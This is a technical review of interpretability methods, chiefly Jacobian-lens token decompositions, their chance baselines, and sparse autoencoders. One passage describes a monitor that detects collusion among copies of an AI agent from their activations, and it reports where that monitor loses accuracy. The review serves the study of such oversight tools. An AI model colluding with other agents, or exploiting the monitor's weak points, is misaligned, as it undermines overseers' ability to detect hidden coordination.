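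Blumensath and Davies cite a condition under which pursuit always picks from the right set, provided the activation is an exact combination of the set's members. The condition holds if, when each direction outside the set is approximated as closely as possible by a weighted sum of the members, the absolute values of the weights never add up to more than 1. For example, if h was formed as 3A + 13B + 15E, the condition fails because the outside direction C equals 0.6A + 0.8B, whose weights add up to 1.4. Pursuit wrongly picks C second. Vocabularies full of related words are unlikely to meet the condition, so the chosen tokens need not be the ones that "really" make up an activation, even if such a set exists.

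One method is to choose the k tokens whose directions have the highest inner products with the activation. An ordinary lens readout does this, apart from the rescaling before the output matrix. The method is reasonable for listing what an activation resembles but poor for reconstructing it, because the inner products of overlapping directions count the same component more than once. In the original example, the highest inner products are 5 for C, 4 for B and 3 for A. With these as weights, C alone explains 14.8%, C and B together explain 5.3%, and all three explain 0%, because their weighted sum, (6, 8, 0), overshoots. Refitting the weights corrects the overshoot, but B and A still take up two places and add nothing to what C explains. Consistent with this, Gurnee and colleagues find that pursuit gives a less redundant list.

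We could instead choose a few directions once and project every activation onto the fixed subspace they span. The projection is unique and needs no search. It is also linear, so the projection of a sum is the sum of the projections. However, the subspace cannot adapt to each activation. The plane through A and B captures 14.8% of h, as much as the best nonnegative sum does. But it captures only 36% of an activation pointing along D, which one token direction would explain completely.

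This difference complicates a control in *A Bag of Concepts?*. Dawlah and colleagues compare the J-space component with a projection onto 16 random directions, drawn once per run. They justify keeping these directions fixed by saying that the J-space is also a readout basis, but their pursuit can select a different 16 tokens for each sentence. Any gap between the component and the projection could therefore reflect the change in selection from sentence to sentence as well as the tokens themselves.

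### The J-space as a geometric object

For a single set S of k token directions, the nonnegative combinations form a cone, the shape that spreads out from the origin between those directions. The cone of A and B is the quarter-plane in which both coordinates are zero or positive. The J-space is the union of all such cones, one for each possible set of k tokens:

𝓕 = ⋃ over all sets S of k tokens { Σ aᵢvᵢ : i in S, aᵢ ≥ 0 }

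Here vᵢ is the J-lens vector of token i and aᵢ is its weight. The J-space is not a subspace, although Dawlah and colleagues, among others, call it one. A subspace contains the sum of any two of its members, but the sum of two vectors built from 25 tokens each may need 50 tokens. A subspace also contains the negative of every member, which a cone usually does not.

The J-space component of an activation x is the nearest point of 𝓕, and the remainder is what is left. Gurnee and colleagues work mainly with the distance between x and that point,

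d(x) = the smallest value of ‖x − y‖ over all y in 𝓕

from which the best explained share follows. If the mean is zero, it is 1 − d(x)²/‖x‖². In the example, d(h) is 12 at every k, and 1 − 144/169 is 14.8%.

The paper's appendix is inconsistent about whether weights can be negative. Its text describes nonnegative combinations, as does the main text, but its formula takes the union of the spans of the k vectors, and its distance function projects onto those spans, which allow negative weights. The appendix later lists "positive coefficients only" as a possible refinement, although the main text already includes that restriction in the definition.

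With spans, the distance from h falls from 12 to 10.8 for one direction, 3 for two and 0 for three. These reductions correspond to the signed shares in the table above. The span version assigns h and −h the same distance, so it does not distinguish an activation that favours a word from one that opposes it. Its shares are always at least as high as the cone version's, because each cone lies inside the corresponding span. The published limit of 10% comes from nonnegative decompositions, so it applies to the cones. The formula as printed could give a larger number.

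Once the tokens are fixed, the nonnegative reconstruction equals the projection onto their span if a full refit gives every token a positive weight. The two differ when the nonnegativity restriction holds a weight at zero. For example, given the set C and D, the nonnegative fit to h uses only C and explains 14.8%, while the projection explains 85.7%. To delete the token part of an activation, Dawlah and colleagues select ten vectors by nonnegative pursuit and then remove the activation's whole projection onto their span, which removes more than the J-space component if any weight was zero.

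The remainder is the part of an activation that remains after subtracting a sum of k J-lens vectors with nonnegative weights. A lens applied to it would still return a ranking of words, although Dawlah and colleagues describe it as "everything the lens cannot see". J-lens vectors span the space, so any nonzero remainder has a nonzero inner product with at least one of them. In the example, the remainder (0, 0, 12) has an inner product of −9.6 with D.

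The distance function can also compare two vocabularies, such as single tokens and a list that includes phrases. Gurnee and colleagues propose measuring both distances on many real activations and taking the root mean square of the differences:

Δ(𝓕, 𝓖) = √( average of (d_𝓕(x) − d_𝓖(x))² )

A one-sided version counts only the activations that 𝓖 reconstructs worse than 𝓕 does, so a value of zero means that 𝓖 does at least as well on every activation in the sample. Two vocabularies with no vector in common can be close by this measure without capturing the same content. For the activation (1, 1), a vocabulary containing only (1, 0) and one containing only (0, 1) leave equal errors but reconstruct different halves of the activation. Two lenses can therefore give similar shares even if they split activations quite differently.

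### Near-synonyms and unstable lists

After Sonnet 4.5 has read only the word "shark" in a list, its J-lens readout already includes "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean". Related words tend to score together because their directions overlap. Ostrow and colleagues show where the overlap comes from. The average Jacobian J breaks down into modes, each of which takes an input pattern rᵢ, multiplies it by a strength σᵢ and returns an output pattern uᵢ. If w is a token's row of the output matrix, its J-lens vector is

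v = Σ σᵢ (uᵢ · w) rᵢ

Every token's vector is therefore a mixture of the same input patterns. Tokens with similar output rows get similar mixtures, and a strong mode can dominate many mixtures.

Suppose pursuit must choose between "ocean" at (1, 0, 0) and "sea" at (0.96, 0.28, 0) for the activation (10, 1.4, 30). Neither vector can explain the activation's third coordinate. The inner products are 10 for "ocean" and 9.992 for "sea", so pursuit picks "ocean", which explains 9.98% of the activation's squared length. Changing 1.4 to 1.5 makes pursuit pick "sea" instead, but the share explained rises only to 10.02%.

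The problem remains when both words are allowed. The best weights for (10, 1.4, 30) are 5.2 for "ocean" and 5 for "sea". Doubling the second number to 2.8 changes the activation by about 4% of its length, but the weight for "sea" rises to 10 and the weight for "ocean" falls to 0.4, which almost removes "ocean" from the description. The share rises from 10.2% to 10.7%.

The explained share is therefore a more reliable measurement than the list of words behind it. A difference between "ocean" at one position and "sea" at the next may mean very little, and, as Gurnee and colleagues also point out, counting the tokens on a list doesn't count ideas. Comparing groups of related words or averaging over many activations makes more sense.

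Molinari and Bettineschi's method for detecting collusion between AI agents, all copies of one model, depends on which tokens the decomposition lists. For each agent, the method decomposes the activation at the end of the agent's public reply into a weighted list of tokens, then divides each weight by the sum of the weights. The amount of a token that two agents share is the geometric mean of their two fractions, so fractions of 0.4 and 0.1 give a shared amount of 0.2. If "secret" is only in one agent's list and "hidden" is only in the other's, the shared amount is zero for both words. The method then looks for pairs of agents that share more with each other than with the remaining agents.

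The method still worked on the benchmark's core scenarios. Across four open models, a run with collusion scored higher than a run without it about 92% of the time (guessing would give 50%). In these scenarios, the method averages over layers and three rounds of conversation, which probably smooths out much of the switching between synonyms. The figure was 52% on a set of scenarios with one observation per agent. Molinari and Bettineschi attribute the drop mainly to the agents' different roles, which give honest pairs something in common too, so unstable lists alone cannot explain it.

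### Splitting a direction instead of an activation

Pursuit works on any vector, including a direction that researchers have extracted from many activations. For a direction, the share explained is a share of its squared length instead of variance. Scaling the direction by a positive number doesn't change this share, because scaling any point in a cone by a positive number gives another point in the cone.

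Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, apply the procedure to a direction called the Assistant Axis. They asked the open model Qwen3-32B the same 50 questions in 31 languages, both without instructions and in 30 roles such as an angel, a hacker or a prisoner. For each language, they subtracted the average activation over answers that fully played a role from the average over the default answers. The axis points from role-play towards the model's usual behaviour as an assistant.

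They then decomposed each axis at layer 32 by nonnegative gradient pursuit. The first token chosen was "recommendations" in 15 languages, "policies" in 11, "activities" in two, and "actions" and "subsidies" in one each. In Chinese, the first two tokens were word fragments, "mitig" and "interven". The logit lens returned nothing interpretable in any language.

The later choices are much harder to interpret. For English, "recommendations" is followed by a closing bracket with a colon, a line break, "Activities", and a Chinese character that means "generation" or "substitute". For German, the second choice is "_website". Pursuit always returns the best available token, even when the remaining vector has little to do with any word, so being on the list does not by itself show that a token is meaningful.

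Persona axes from two languages can share a first token and still differ. The cosine between an axis and the English one ranges from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish, and it averages 0.577 over the nine languages with the least text on the web. Tamil is one of those nine, yet its first token is "recommendations", as in English. The first token is only the best match in the vocabulary, and two directions can share it while most of their length lies outside that token's direction. If the persona axes resemble Gurnee and colleagues' concept vectors, where even 16 tokens explained only 6–7% of the variance, a shared first token accounts for a very small part of them.

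Yoo and colleagues also ranked all tokens by their inner product with each axis. For English, the ranking begins with "recommendations", "Activities" and "assistance", which overlaps with the results of pursuit. But the top-ranked token matches pursuit's first choice in only four of the 31 languages. In German, for example, the ranking starts with "Activities" instead. The first round of pursuit also ranks tokens by inner product, so the top tokens would have to match if both calculations had used the same vectors. One calculation probably rescaled the J-lens vectors to equal length and the other did not.

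Because the weights are nonnegative, the decomposition covers only the assistant end of the axis. The words for the role-playing end come from the bottom of the ranking, where Chinese words for "eternal" and "forever" are common. Measuring how much of the role-playing end is explained by token directions would require reversing the axis and running pursuit again. The share could be different, as it was for h and −h.

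## Computing the explained share and correcting for chance

Pursuit can reconstruct part of any activation from any large set of directions, even directions unrelated to words. So to interpret the share that token directions explain, we need to know how much random directions would explain under the same rules. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses this comparison twice for Claude Sonnet 4.5, first to decide how many token directions to count and then to measure how much variance they explain.

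### Occupancy and the excess share

At each layer and position, Gurnee and colleagues approximate the residual stream by a nonnegative sum of K J-lens vectors and increase K step by step. They do the same with a control set of random directions. Every added vector improves the reconstruction, but the improvements shrink. Occupancy is the value of K beyond which another J-lens vector improves the reconstruction less than another random direction does.

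These invented numbers show the calculation. All figures are percentages of the variance.

| Round | Gain from token directions | Gain from random directions | Running excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 0.50 | 2.50 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.45 | 3.55 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.43 | 4.02 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.42 | 4.20 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.41 | 4.19 |
| 6 | 0.3 | 0.40 | 4.09 |

Occupancy is 4 here, and the excess over the control peaks at that point. Later rounds still raise the total share from token directions, from 6.0% to 6.7%, but they add less than the control does, so the excess falls. Allowing more vectors would therefore only reduce the excess, so stopping too early can't explain a small one.

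In Sonnet 4.5, occupancy is near zero through the first third of the layers. It then rises to a plateau with a median of around 25 in the workspace layers, which run from about 38% to 92% of the model's depth. The researchers set K to each layer's median occupancy and measured how much more variance the J-lens vectors explained than the control. In the five workspace layers they report, the excess never went above 10%.

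The median is a compromise because occupancy varies across positions. A K of 25 leaves out useful vectors where occupancy is 40 and includes useless ones where it is 10, so it slightly understates the best excess in both cases. The definition also implies that the last few tokens on a list of 25 fit the activation hardly better than random directions would, so they deserve little weight as a description of what the model represents.

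### How much chance explains

The size of the correction depends on whether the random directions are fixed in advance or chosen to fit the activation. The rough, unpublished calculation below assumes a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide, as in open models such as Llama-3.1-8B, for which *jspace-lenses* provides fitted lenses.

When an activation and a random direction in 4096 dimensions are both scaled to length 1, their inner product is close to normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√4096, or 1/64. The share that the direction explains is the square of this inner product, which averages 1/4096, or 0.024%. Twenty-five fixed random directions therefore explain about 25/4096, or 0.6%. If weights must be nonnegative, the share drops to 0.3%, because about half of the directions have a negative inner product with the activation and can't contribute.

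Now let the procedure choose from 100,000 random directions, roughly the size of a vocabulary. The largest of 100,000 normally distributed values is typically about 4.4 standard deviations above the mean. The best single direction then explains (4.4/64)², or 0.47%, about 19 times as much as a fixed one. The 25 largest values run from about 4.4 down to 3.5 standard deviations, and their squares average about 14. Together, these directions explain about

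25 × 14 / 4096 = 8.5%

Small overlaps between the chosen directions lower this figure a little, and pursuit raises it a little because it picks each direction to fit what the earlier ones left unexplained. A vocabulary of meaningless directions would still explain on the order of 10% of the variance.

| Random directions to choose from | Chance share, k = 16 | Chance share, k = 25 |
|---|---|---|
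| Only k, with no choice | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| 10,000 | 4.1% | 5.9% |
| 100,000 | 5.8% | 8.5% |
| 200,000 | 6.3% | 9.3% |

Whether directions are chosen from the vocabulary affects the chance share much more than the vocabulary's exact size does. Doubling the model's width halves every figure in the table. These chance shares don't depend on the activation, because random directions that are equally likely to point any way fit every activation equally well on average.

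### An unclear control

The paper describes its central result in two ways. In the methods section, the J-space component accounts for at most 10% of "total activation variance". In the section on capacity, 10% is the upper limit on how much more variance the component explains than a random control. *J-Space* uses the second description. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026), a commentary by two neuroscientists whose theory of consciousness inspired much of the work, gives the figure as less than 10% of the variance in any layer and doesn't mention a control.

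How far these descriptions differ depends on the control, which the paper calls a "same-size random control set". This could mean K random directions, to match the K chosen tokens, or a random set as large as the vocabulary, from which pursuit also chooses K. The appendix doesn't specify which. According to the paper, the released code covers fitting and applying the lens and includes the prompts, so it may not settle the question either.

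If the control uses K fixed directions, the two descriptions nearly agree, because an excess of 10% would mean a total of about 10.6%. If the control directions are chosen from 100,000, the same excess would mean a total of about 18.5% at a width of 4,096, or about 14% at 8,192. Anthropic doesn't disclose the width of Sonnet 4.5. If the total is instead at most 10%, the excess over a control chosen this way could be as low as one or two percentage points. The two descriptions most likely differ because the methods section restates the capacity result loosely.

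The occupancy figures suggest that the control directions were selected for how much variance they explain. At any width, the best 25 picks from 100,000 random directions each explain about 12 to 19 times as much as a fixed random direction. If the control used fixed directions, even a meaningless vocabulary would appear to have an occupancy of several hundred. An occupancy of only 25 for real token directions would then be surprising, and one near zero in the early layers would be even more so.

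This inference isn't conclusive, because J-lens vectors overlap more than random directions do, and in the early layers they lie in a small part of the space, so activations might lie mostly outside it. On either reading, though, about 80% or more of the variance lies outside the token-linked part, unless Sonnet 4.5 has a width below 4,096, which is unlikely for a model of its size.

How the researchers drew the random directions also matters. Elsewhere in the paper, they use three kinds of control:

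- **Isotropic directions** point every way equally often. The researchers use them as the baseline for how strongly later layers amplify a direction.
- **Covariance-matched directions** favour the same parts of the space as the directions under study. They serve as the baseline for the features of a sparse autoencoder.
- **Rotated J-lens vectors** come from turning the whole set of J-lens vectors at random. The rotation keeps the angles between the vectors but removes their relation to the rest of the model. The researchers use them in their study of attention.

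An isotropic control can overstate the excess. Suppose half of the variance lies in 100 of the 4,096 dimensions. Twenty-five fixed random directions within those 100 dimensions would explain a quarter of that half, or 12.5% of the total, compared with 0.6% for isotropic directions. If J-lens vectors tend to lie in high-variance parts of the space, they will explain more variance than an isotropic control for a reason unrelated to words. A covariance-matched control would remove this advantage.

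An isotropic control can also make the excess too small. Many tokens are near-duplicates, such as the singular and plural of a word or the same word with and without a capital letter. If 100,000 vectors fell into 10,000 groups of ten identical ones, pursuit would have only 10,000 distinct directions to choose from, and the chance share would be 5.9% instead of 8.5%. A control with 100,000 independent directions would subtract too much. A rotated copy of the J-lens vectors avoids this problem because it has the same groups of near-duplicates.

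### Shares of activations, concept vectors and probes

The paper reports token-linked shares for three kinds of vector. They measure different things, and averaging or comparing them directly would be a mistake.

| Vector | k | Token-linked share | Control subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole activations | Median occupancy, about 25 | At most 10% | Yes |
| Concept vectors | 16 | Median of 6–7% | None reported |
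| Probes for unspoken intermediates | 25 | Roughly 10–15% | None reported |

An activation contains everything the model holds at one position, including grammar, formatting, the topic and clues about the next word. The 10% figure is a share of that total.

A concept vector is the activation for one concept minus the average activation for other concepts, which removes what the concepts have in common. A share of 6–7% therefore means that token directions account for 6–7% of what distinguishes one concept from the others, not that the concept takes up 6–7% of an activation.

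The probes represent concepts that the model has to infer, such as China in a question that never names it. To compute each probe, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations over prompts that hint at the same concept through different cues and ask different questions about it, then subtracted the average over all the concepts.

Averaging over prompts changes what the share measures, because it shrinks whatever varies independently between prompts. Suppose each activation has a token-linked part with a squared length of 1 that is the same in every prompt, and another part with a squared length of 9 that is unrelated from prompt to prompt. The token-linked share of a single activation is 10%. Averaging over nine prompts shrinks the unrelated part to a squared length of about 1, so the share rises to about 50%. The real probes stay at 10–15% despite the averaging. This suggests that the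 remainder isn't just noise from individual prompts, and that most of what the model consistently represents about an inferred concept lies outside the token directions.

The higher share for inferred concepts (10–15%, compared with 6–7% for concepts the prompt names) does not by itself show that they are more token-linked, because the probes could use 25 vectors instead of 16. At a width of 4,096 and with 100,000 directions to choose from, that change alone raises the chance share from 5.8% to 8.5%. A fair comparison would need the same k and the same control for both kinds of vector.

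Both raw shares are also too close to these chance levels to establish a special link to words on their own. A wider model would have lower chance levels and so leave more room for a real effect. The interventions are better evidence because swapping the small token-linked part changed the model's answers far more often than swapping the much larger remainder did.

### What changes the figure

Several choices can change the share without any change in the model. Most of them leave signs that a careful measurement would pick up.

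| Choice | Effect on the share | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Number of vectors, k | The total rises with k, while the excess peaks at occupancy. | The total and the excess separate in a plot against k. |
| Centring | A constant mean enters the total and can make the token part look larger or smaller. | The same tokens appear in every list, or a constant reconstruction scores well. |
| A few very large coordinates | They can dominate the total and push the token share towards zero. | The share jumps after dropping those coordinates. |
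| Layer | Early layers have almost no excess, and the share varies across the workspace layers. | Occupancy rises sharply about a third of the way through the model. |
| Token position | Some positions have many more active vectors than others. | The percentiles spread widely around the median. |
| Lens | Another lens supplies different directions and splits the activation differently. | The share changes while k, the vocabulary and the activations stay the same. |
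| Vocabulary | More directions raise both the total and the chance share. | The control rises along with the total. |

Of these, centring and large coordinates are the most serious for comparisons between studies, because they change the denominator. In the earlier three-number example, leaving in the mean lowered the token share from 8% to 0.6%. In the capacity section, the researchers don't mention subtracting a mean or specify whether they averaged the shares of individual activations or pooled the variance first, so anyone trying to reproduce the 10% figure would have to guess at both.

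Pooling gives more weight to activations far from the mean, so a large gap between the pooled share and the average share suggests that a few unusual positions dominate the total. These positions may be near the start of a text, since the published code excludes the first 16 positions when it fits the lens.

The choice of vocabulary can change both the real share and the chance share. Adding a direction for "photosynthesis" lets the decomposition capture a concept it could previously reach only through the fragment "phot", but it also gives pursuit one more direction to fit by chance. To separate these effects, a researcher could add the same number of random directions instead and compare the two increases in explained share.

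Applying one layer's token directions to another layer's activations could still produce a believable explained share. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training*, a release of lenses for an open model at different stages of its training, warns about the conventions behind the calculation, including that "layer ℓ" means the residual stream as it leaves layer ℓ, not as it enters. Its author made four wrong attempts before getting the conventions right. Each one returned plausible numbers, and only a comparison with a published lens revealed the errors.

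### Measurements on other models

It isn't clear whether anyone has independently measured the share on an open-weight model. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) includes a replication on such a model by Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. The collection's introduction describes the replication as covering some of the paper's findings but doesn't list the share among them. The reproductions on Gemma and GPT-2 discussed earlier compared the words that different lenses return, which doesn't test the 10% limit. Dawlah and colleagues and Molinari and Bettineschi decomposed activations in open models, but for other purposes.

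Researchers can measure the explained share with existing Jacobian lenses. *Welcome to the J-Space* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) announces lenses for 12 models, including versions of Gemma, Llama, GPT-OSS and Qwen. *jspace-lenses* offers lenses for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, each fitted on 1,000 prompts. It estimates the Jacobian from random projections instead of computing every row, which could add noise to the token directions and affect the explained share.

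A replication would also need to account for the model's width. With 25 vectors and 100,000 directions to choose from, a raw share of 8% is about the chance level at a width of 4,096 but nearly twice the chance level at 8,192. Two models could therefore have the same raw share even though token directions explain real structure in only one of them. Reporting the total and the control separately would make the results comparable and show which reading of the original figure is more accurate.

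### How many concepts 25 vectors represent

An occupancy of 25 may correspond to fewer than 25 separate ideas. Dehaene and Naccache noted in their first draft that 25 is far more than the three or four items usually estimated for human working memory. They argued that describing the contents by output tokens may inflate the count, because several tokens can refer to different aspects of one object or scene. They suggested that the J-space might be better understood as holding a single "state of mind".

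They developed their commentary alongside the paper and added a response to a later experiment that tests this more directly. In that experiment, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model lists of 80 comma-separated words and applied the lens at each comma. They counted a word as present if it was among the readout's top 25 tokens at any workspace layer.

When the words were unrelated, only about six of those read so far were present at any comma. The number stayed flat as the list grew, and older words dropped out, leaving only the most recent few. At a single layer, 79% of the way through the model, only one or two words were present. The paper reports results at 25 evenly spaced layers, of which 14 fall in the workspace range. The combined count across these layers would be one or two if all 14 held the same words, and between 14 and 28 if they all held different words. The combined count of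 about six therefore suggests that the layers differ somewhat but overlap a lot.

Lists from a single category gave a very different result. Within the first few words of a list of animals, nearly all 80 animals were present, including those the model hadn't read yet. The model can't have been remembering those unread words, so the natural interpretation is that it represented the category "animals", which raised the scores of many animal words together.

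Changing the category quickly cleared the old words from the readout. After eight animals, a single colour filled the readout with colour words. In lists of four 20-word blocks, each category appeared at the start of its block, stayed until the end, and disappeared within a few words of the next block. Individual words lasted much longer within a block than in a list of unrelated words. This suggests that a change of topic clears the readout, and that the number of words since an item appeared matters less.

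The counts of 25 and six come from different measurements, so dividing one by the other doesn't give the number of vectors per concept. Occupancy is the number of vectors that pursuit selects at one layer and position, while the word-list experiment counts listed words near the top of a ranking. Changing the cutoff of 25 affects how many words qualify, but the researchers found that the main pattern stays the same.

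Dehaene and Naccache interpret the new results as showing one or two coherent ideas per layer and about six in total. This reading is reasonable for lists of unrelated words, but it may not be a general limit on capacity. The count could be low partly because a language model can use attention to retrieve information from earlier positions, so it has little need to keep every old word active at each new comma.

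In an experiment that supports a more flexible limit, researchers asked the model to copy a sentence while concentrating on both citrus fruits and farm animals. When words for one concept were among the top ten tokens at a position, words for the other were also among them 46% of the time. The rate was 53% in a control that paired readouts from different prompts, so the two concepts barely interfered.

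The result changed when the second task was to work out 3² − 2. The concept and the arithmetic answer appeared together 9% of the time, compared with 29% in the control. The answer reached the top five at some point in the response in 72% of trials, down from 95% when the model did the arithmetic alone. How much the model can represent at once therefore seems to depend on what it is doing with the contents, and a single count of vectors or concepts can't capture that.

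## How much trained decompositions explain

The Jacobian lens selects directions for their effect on the model's output and is not fitted to reconstruct activations. Several other methods learn their directions from the activations, so their results indicate how much activation variance a short description could explain if it were not limited to vocabulary tokens.

### Sparse autoencoders

Pursuit searches a fixed set of directions separately for each activation. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns both the directions and a quick rule for choosing among them. Gemma Scope 2, which Google DeepMind (2025) announced in December 2025, provides SAEs for every layer of Google's open Gemma 3 models. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, define an SAE by two equations. For an activation x,

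f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The first equation is the encoder, which gives every feature a score and uses the sparsity rule σ to set most of the scores to zero. The second is the decoder, which adds the directions of the active features, weighted by their scores, to a constant b_dec. Each feature has its own direction. The list of directions is called the dictionary, and it usually has many more entries than the activation has dimensions.

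SAEs differ mainly in the sparsity rule. ReLU sets only negative scores to zero, so training also has to penalise the sum of the scores. TopK keeps the K highest scores. JumpReLU, the rule in Gemma Scope 2, learns a threshold for each feature and leaves a score unchanged if it exceeds the threshold. Training then minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active features)

A larger λ gives fewer active features and a larger error. Papers call the average number of active features L0.

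The three-number activation from the first section differs from the mean by (6, 2, 3). If an SAE's b_dec equals the mean and its learned directions are (1, 0, 0), (0, 0.6, 0.8) and (0, 0.8, −0.6), the inner products of those directions with the difference give scores of 6, 3.6 and −0.2. A threshold of 1 keeps the first two scores, and the decoder reconstructs the difference as (6, 2.16, 2.88). The squared error is 0.04 out of 49, so the share explained is 99.9%. Keeping only the highest score would explain 36/49, or 73%. The token direction in the same example explained 8%.

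The constant b_dec gives SAEs a small advantage in such comparisons because it supplies the mean without using an active feature. A sum of token directions has no constant term unless researchers subtract the mean beforehand.

### Dictionary size and active features

The explained share rises with the number of active features, for the same reason it rises with k in pursuit. It also rises with the size of the dictionary, because a larger dictionary can have more specific directions. Suppose an SAE has a general dog feature whose direction has a cosine of 0.8 with an activation about a terrier. Alone, that feature explains 0.8², or 64%, of the activation's variance. If a larger SAE had a terrier feature with a cosine of 0.9, it would explain 81%, still with one active feature. Researchers call the breakup of general features into more specific ones feature splitting.

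Gemma Scope 2's dictionaries have about 16,000 to 1 million features, with a target of 10 to 150 active at a time. McDougall and colleagues plot the unexplained variance across these settings rather than giving a single figure. In the 1-billion-parameter model, wider SAEs and more active features improved reconstruction but had little effect on how interpretable the features were. *SAEBench* (2025), a suite of tests for SAEs, also found that larger dictionaries generally reconstruct better, but in some designs they were worse at isolating a concept. It recommends 50 to 150 active features as a compromise across its tests.

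The training method also affects how much variance an SAE explains. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports a better trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction than standard training on two models, at dictionary sizes of 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000. The share measured on one SAE is therefore not an upper limit for SAEs of the same size.

These papers do not subtract what random directions would explain, and at these settings the correction could be large. The rough calculation used earlier for random vocabularies, adjusted for overlaps between the chosen directions, gives these chance shares at a width of 4,096:

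| Random dictionary | Active directions | Chance share |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 10 | 3% |
| 16,000 | 100 | 17% |
| 1 million | 150 | More than a third |

A trained SAE should do much better than this, but its raw share of variance at an L0 of 150 can't be compared with an excess over chance at k = 25. The 99.7% from the first section isn't typical either, because that SAE reached it at one token position in a narrow task.

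### The variance that SAEs leave unexplained

Leo Gao and colleagues found in 2024 that the error of increasingly large SAEs is best fitted by a power law plus a constant. This suggests that some error would remain however large the dictionary, and so that missing features are not its only cause. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the variance that SAEs leave unexplained in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models.

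They measured how much of the error e = x − x̂ a linear function of the activation x can predict. They fitted a matrix B on about 150,000 activations to make Bx as close as possible to e, and tested it on another 97,000. Bx is the linear error, and e − Bx is the nonlinear error.

A missing feature would show up in the linear error. If its direction is nearly at right angles to those of the other active features, the amount of it in an activation is close to a projection, which is linear. An SAE without that feature leaves the projection in the error, where B can recover it. When an encoder activates the wrong features, no single matrix can predict the resulting error for all inputs.

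The matrix predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance of the error, depending on the SAE, and about half in a typical case. It predicted less for SAEs with larger dictionaries. In the middle layers, the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant as the dictionary grew at a fixed L0. These two results fit together, because

nonlinear unexplained share = total unexplained share × (1 − predictable fraction of the error)

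As a made-up example, suppose a small SAE leaves 25% of the variance unexplained and B predicts half of that error. The other half, 12.5% of the total variance, is the nonlinear part. If a larger SAE leaves 20% unexplained and B predicts 37.5% of that error, the nonlinear part is still 12.5% of the total variance, so all the improvement came from the linear part, which fell from 12.5% to 7.5%.

Uniform shrinkage doesn't fully explain the linearly predictable error, although the reconstructions in Gemma's SAEs are about 10% shorter than the activations. If x̂ were always 0.9x, the error would be 0.1x, and the predicted error would point in the same direction as the activation. Its cosine with the activation was only around 0.5. An error of 0.1x would also have only 0.1², or 1%, of the activation's squared length.

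The error's length was even more predictable than its direction. A linear function of the activation explained 70% to 95% of the variation in the error's squared length. Large SAEs also did badly on the same tokens as small ones, so how much of an activation an SAE explains depends heavily on the text the activation comes from.

Further tests support the idea that the nonlinear part of the error differs in kind from the linear part. Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on each part. The SAE for the linear part left 54% of its variance unexplained, and the one for the nonlinear part left 59%. Features from the linear part also scored about five percentage points higher on an automated interpretability test. These differences are modest, and the nonlinear error isn't pure noise, since its SAE explained about 41% of it.

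Selecting features with gradient pursuit, the method used for the J-space, instead of the encoder reduced the total unexplained variance by 3–5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. SAE reconstructions from earlier components of the network could predict up to about 10% of the total error. Engels and colleagues extrapolate from trends in a few middle layers that even very large SAEs would keep some linear error as well as the nonlinear part, but in other layers the nonlinear error fell somewhat as dictionaries grew. Gemma Scope 2 still lists finding truly nonlinear features in this "dark matter" as an open problem.

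### Prediction loss after substitution

Another way to judge a reconstruction is to put it in place of the activation and let the model continue. If the model still predicts the next token well, the reconstruction has kept what the later layers need. The usual measure is cross-entropy loss, the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the actual next token. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) turns it into a percentage:

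loss recovered = 1 − (L_SAE − L) / (L_zero − L)

Here L is the model's normal loss, L_SAE is the loss when the reconstruction replaces the activation, and L_zero is the loss when zeros replace it.

Substituting the zero vector damages the model's predictions badly, so this percentage can be high even when the SAE makes them noticeably worse. Suppose L is 2.0, L_zero is 10.0 and L_SAE is 2.4. The SAE recovers 95% of the loss, but the typical probability of the correct token has fallen by about a third (e^−0.4 is 0.67). McDougall and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting the increase in loss, which is 0.4 here.

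Variance explained and loss can diverge in either direction, as in the first section's example with "8" and "6". In Gemma Scope 2, SAEs for the residual stream left about as much variance unexplained as SAEs for the outputs of individual sublayers, but substituting their reconstructions consistently raised the loss more. This is probably because an error in reconstructing the whole stream affects everything the next layer reads, while an error in one sublayer's output affects only one contribution to the stream.

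Wes Gurnee reported in 2024 that SAE errors raise the loss more than random perturbations of the same length, which suggested that SAEs miss something especially important. Follow-up work summarised by Engels and colleagues found that the gap disappears if the random perturbation points along the difference between two real activations. The original perturbations were isotropic, so they fell mostly in directions where activations hardly vary, which made them too weak a baseline.

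Engels and colleagues also found that the linear and nonlinear parts of the error each raise the loss roughly in proportion to their size. Variance is therefore a fair guide to importance within SAE error, though not for token directions.

Researchers can also train SAEs directly to preserve the model's predictions. For some of the SAEs in Gemma Scope 2, a short final phase of training minimises a weighted average of the squared error and the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the reconstruction. An SAE tuned this way could explain slightly less variance but still be a better substitute for the activation.

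### Principal components

Principal component analysis (PCA) sets an upper limit on what any fixed set of directions can explain. It finds the direction along which activations vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variance, and so on. If λ₁, λ₂, … are the variances along these directions in descending order, the first k explain

(λ₁ + … + λₖ) / (sum of all λ)

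If the components have variances of 60, 25, 10 and 5, the first explains 60% of the total variance and the first two explain 85%. No other fixed subspace with the same number of dimensions explains a larger pooled share. With as many components as the activation has dimensions, the share is 100%.

Methods that select different directions for each activation can exceed this limit. Suppose activations have three coordinates, and exactly one, chosen at random, is 1 or −1 while the others are 0. Each coordinate has a third of the variance, so one principal component explains 33%. A dictionary with the six directions along the positive and negative axes explains 100% with one active feature, because the active feature can match the nonzero coordinate and its sign in each activation.

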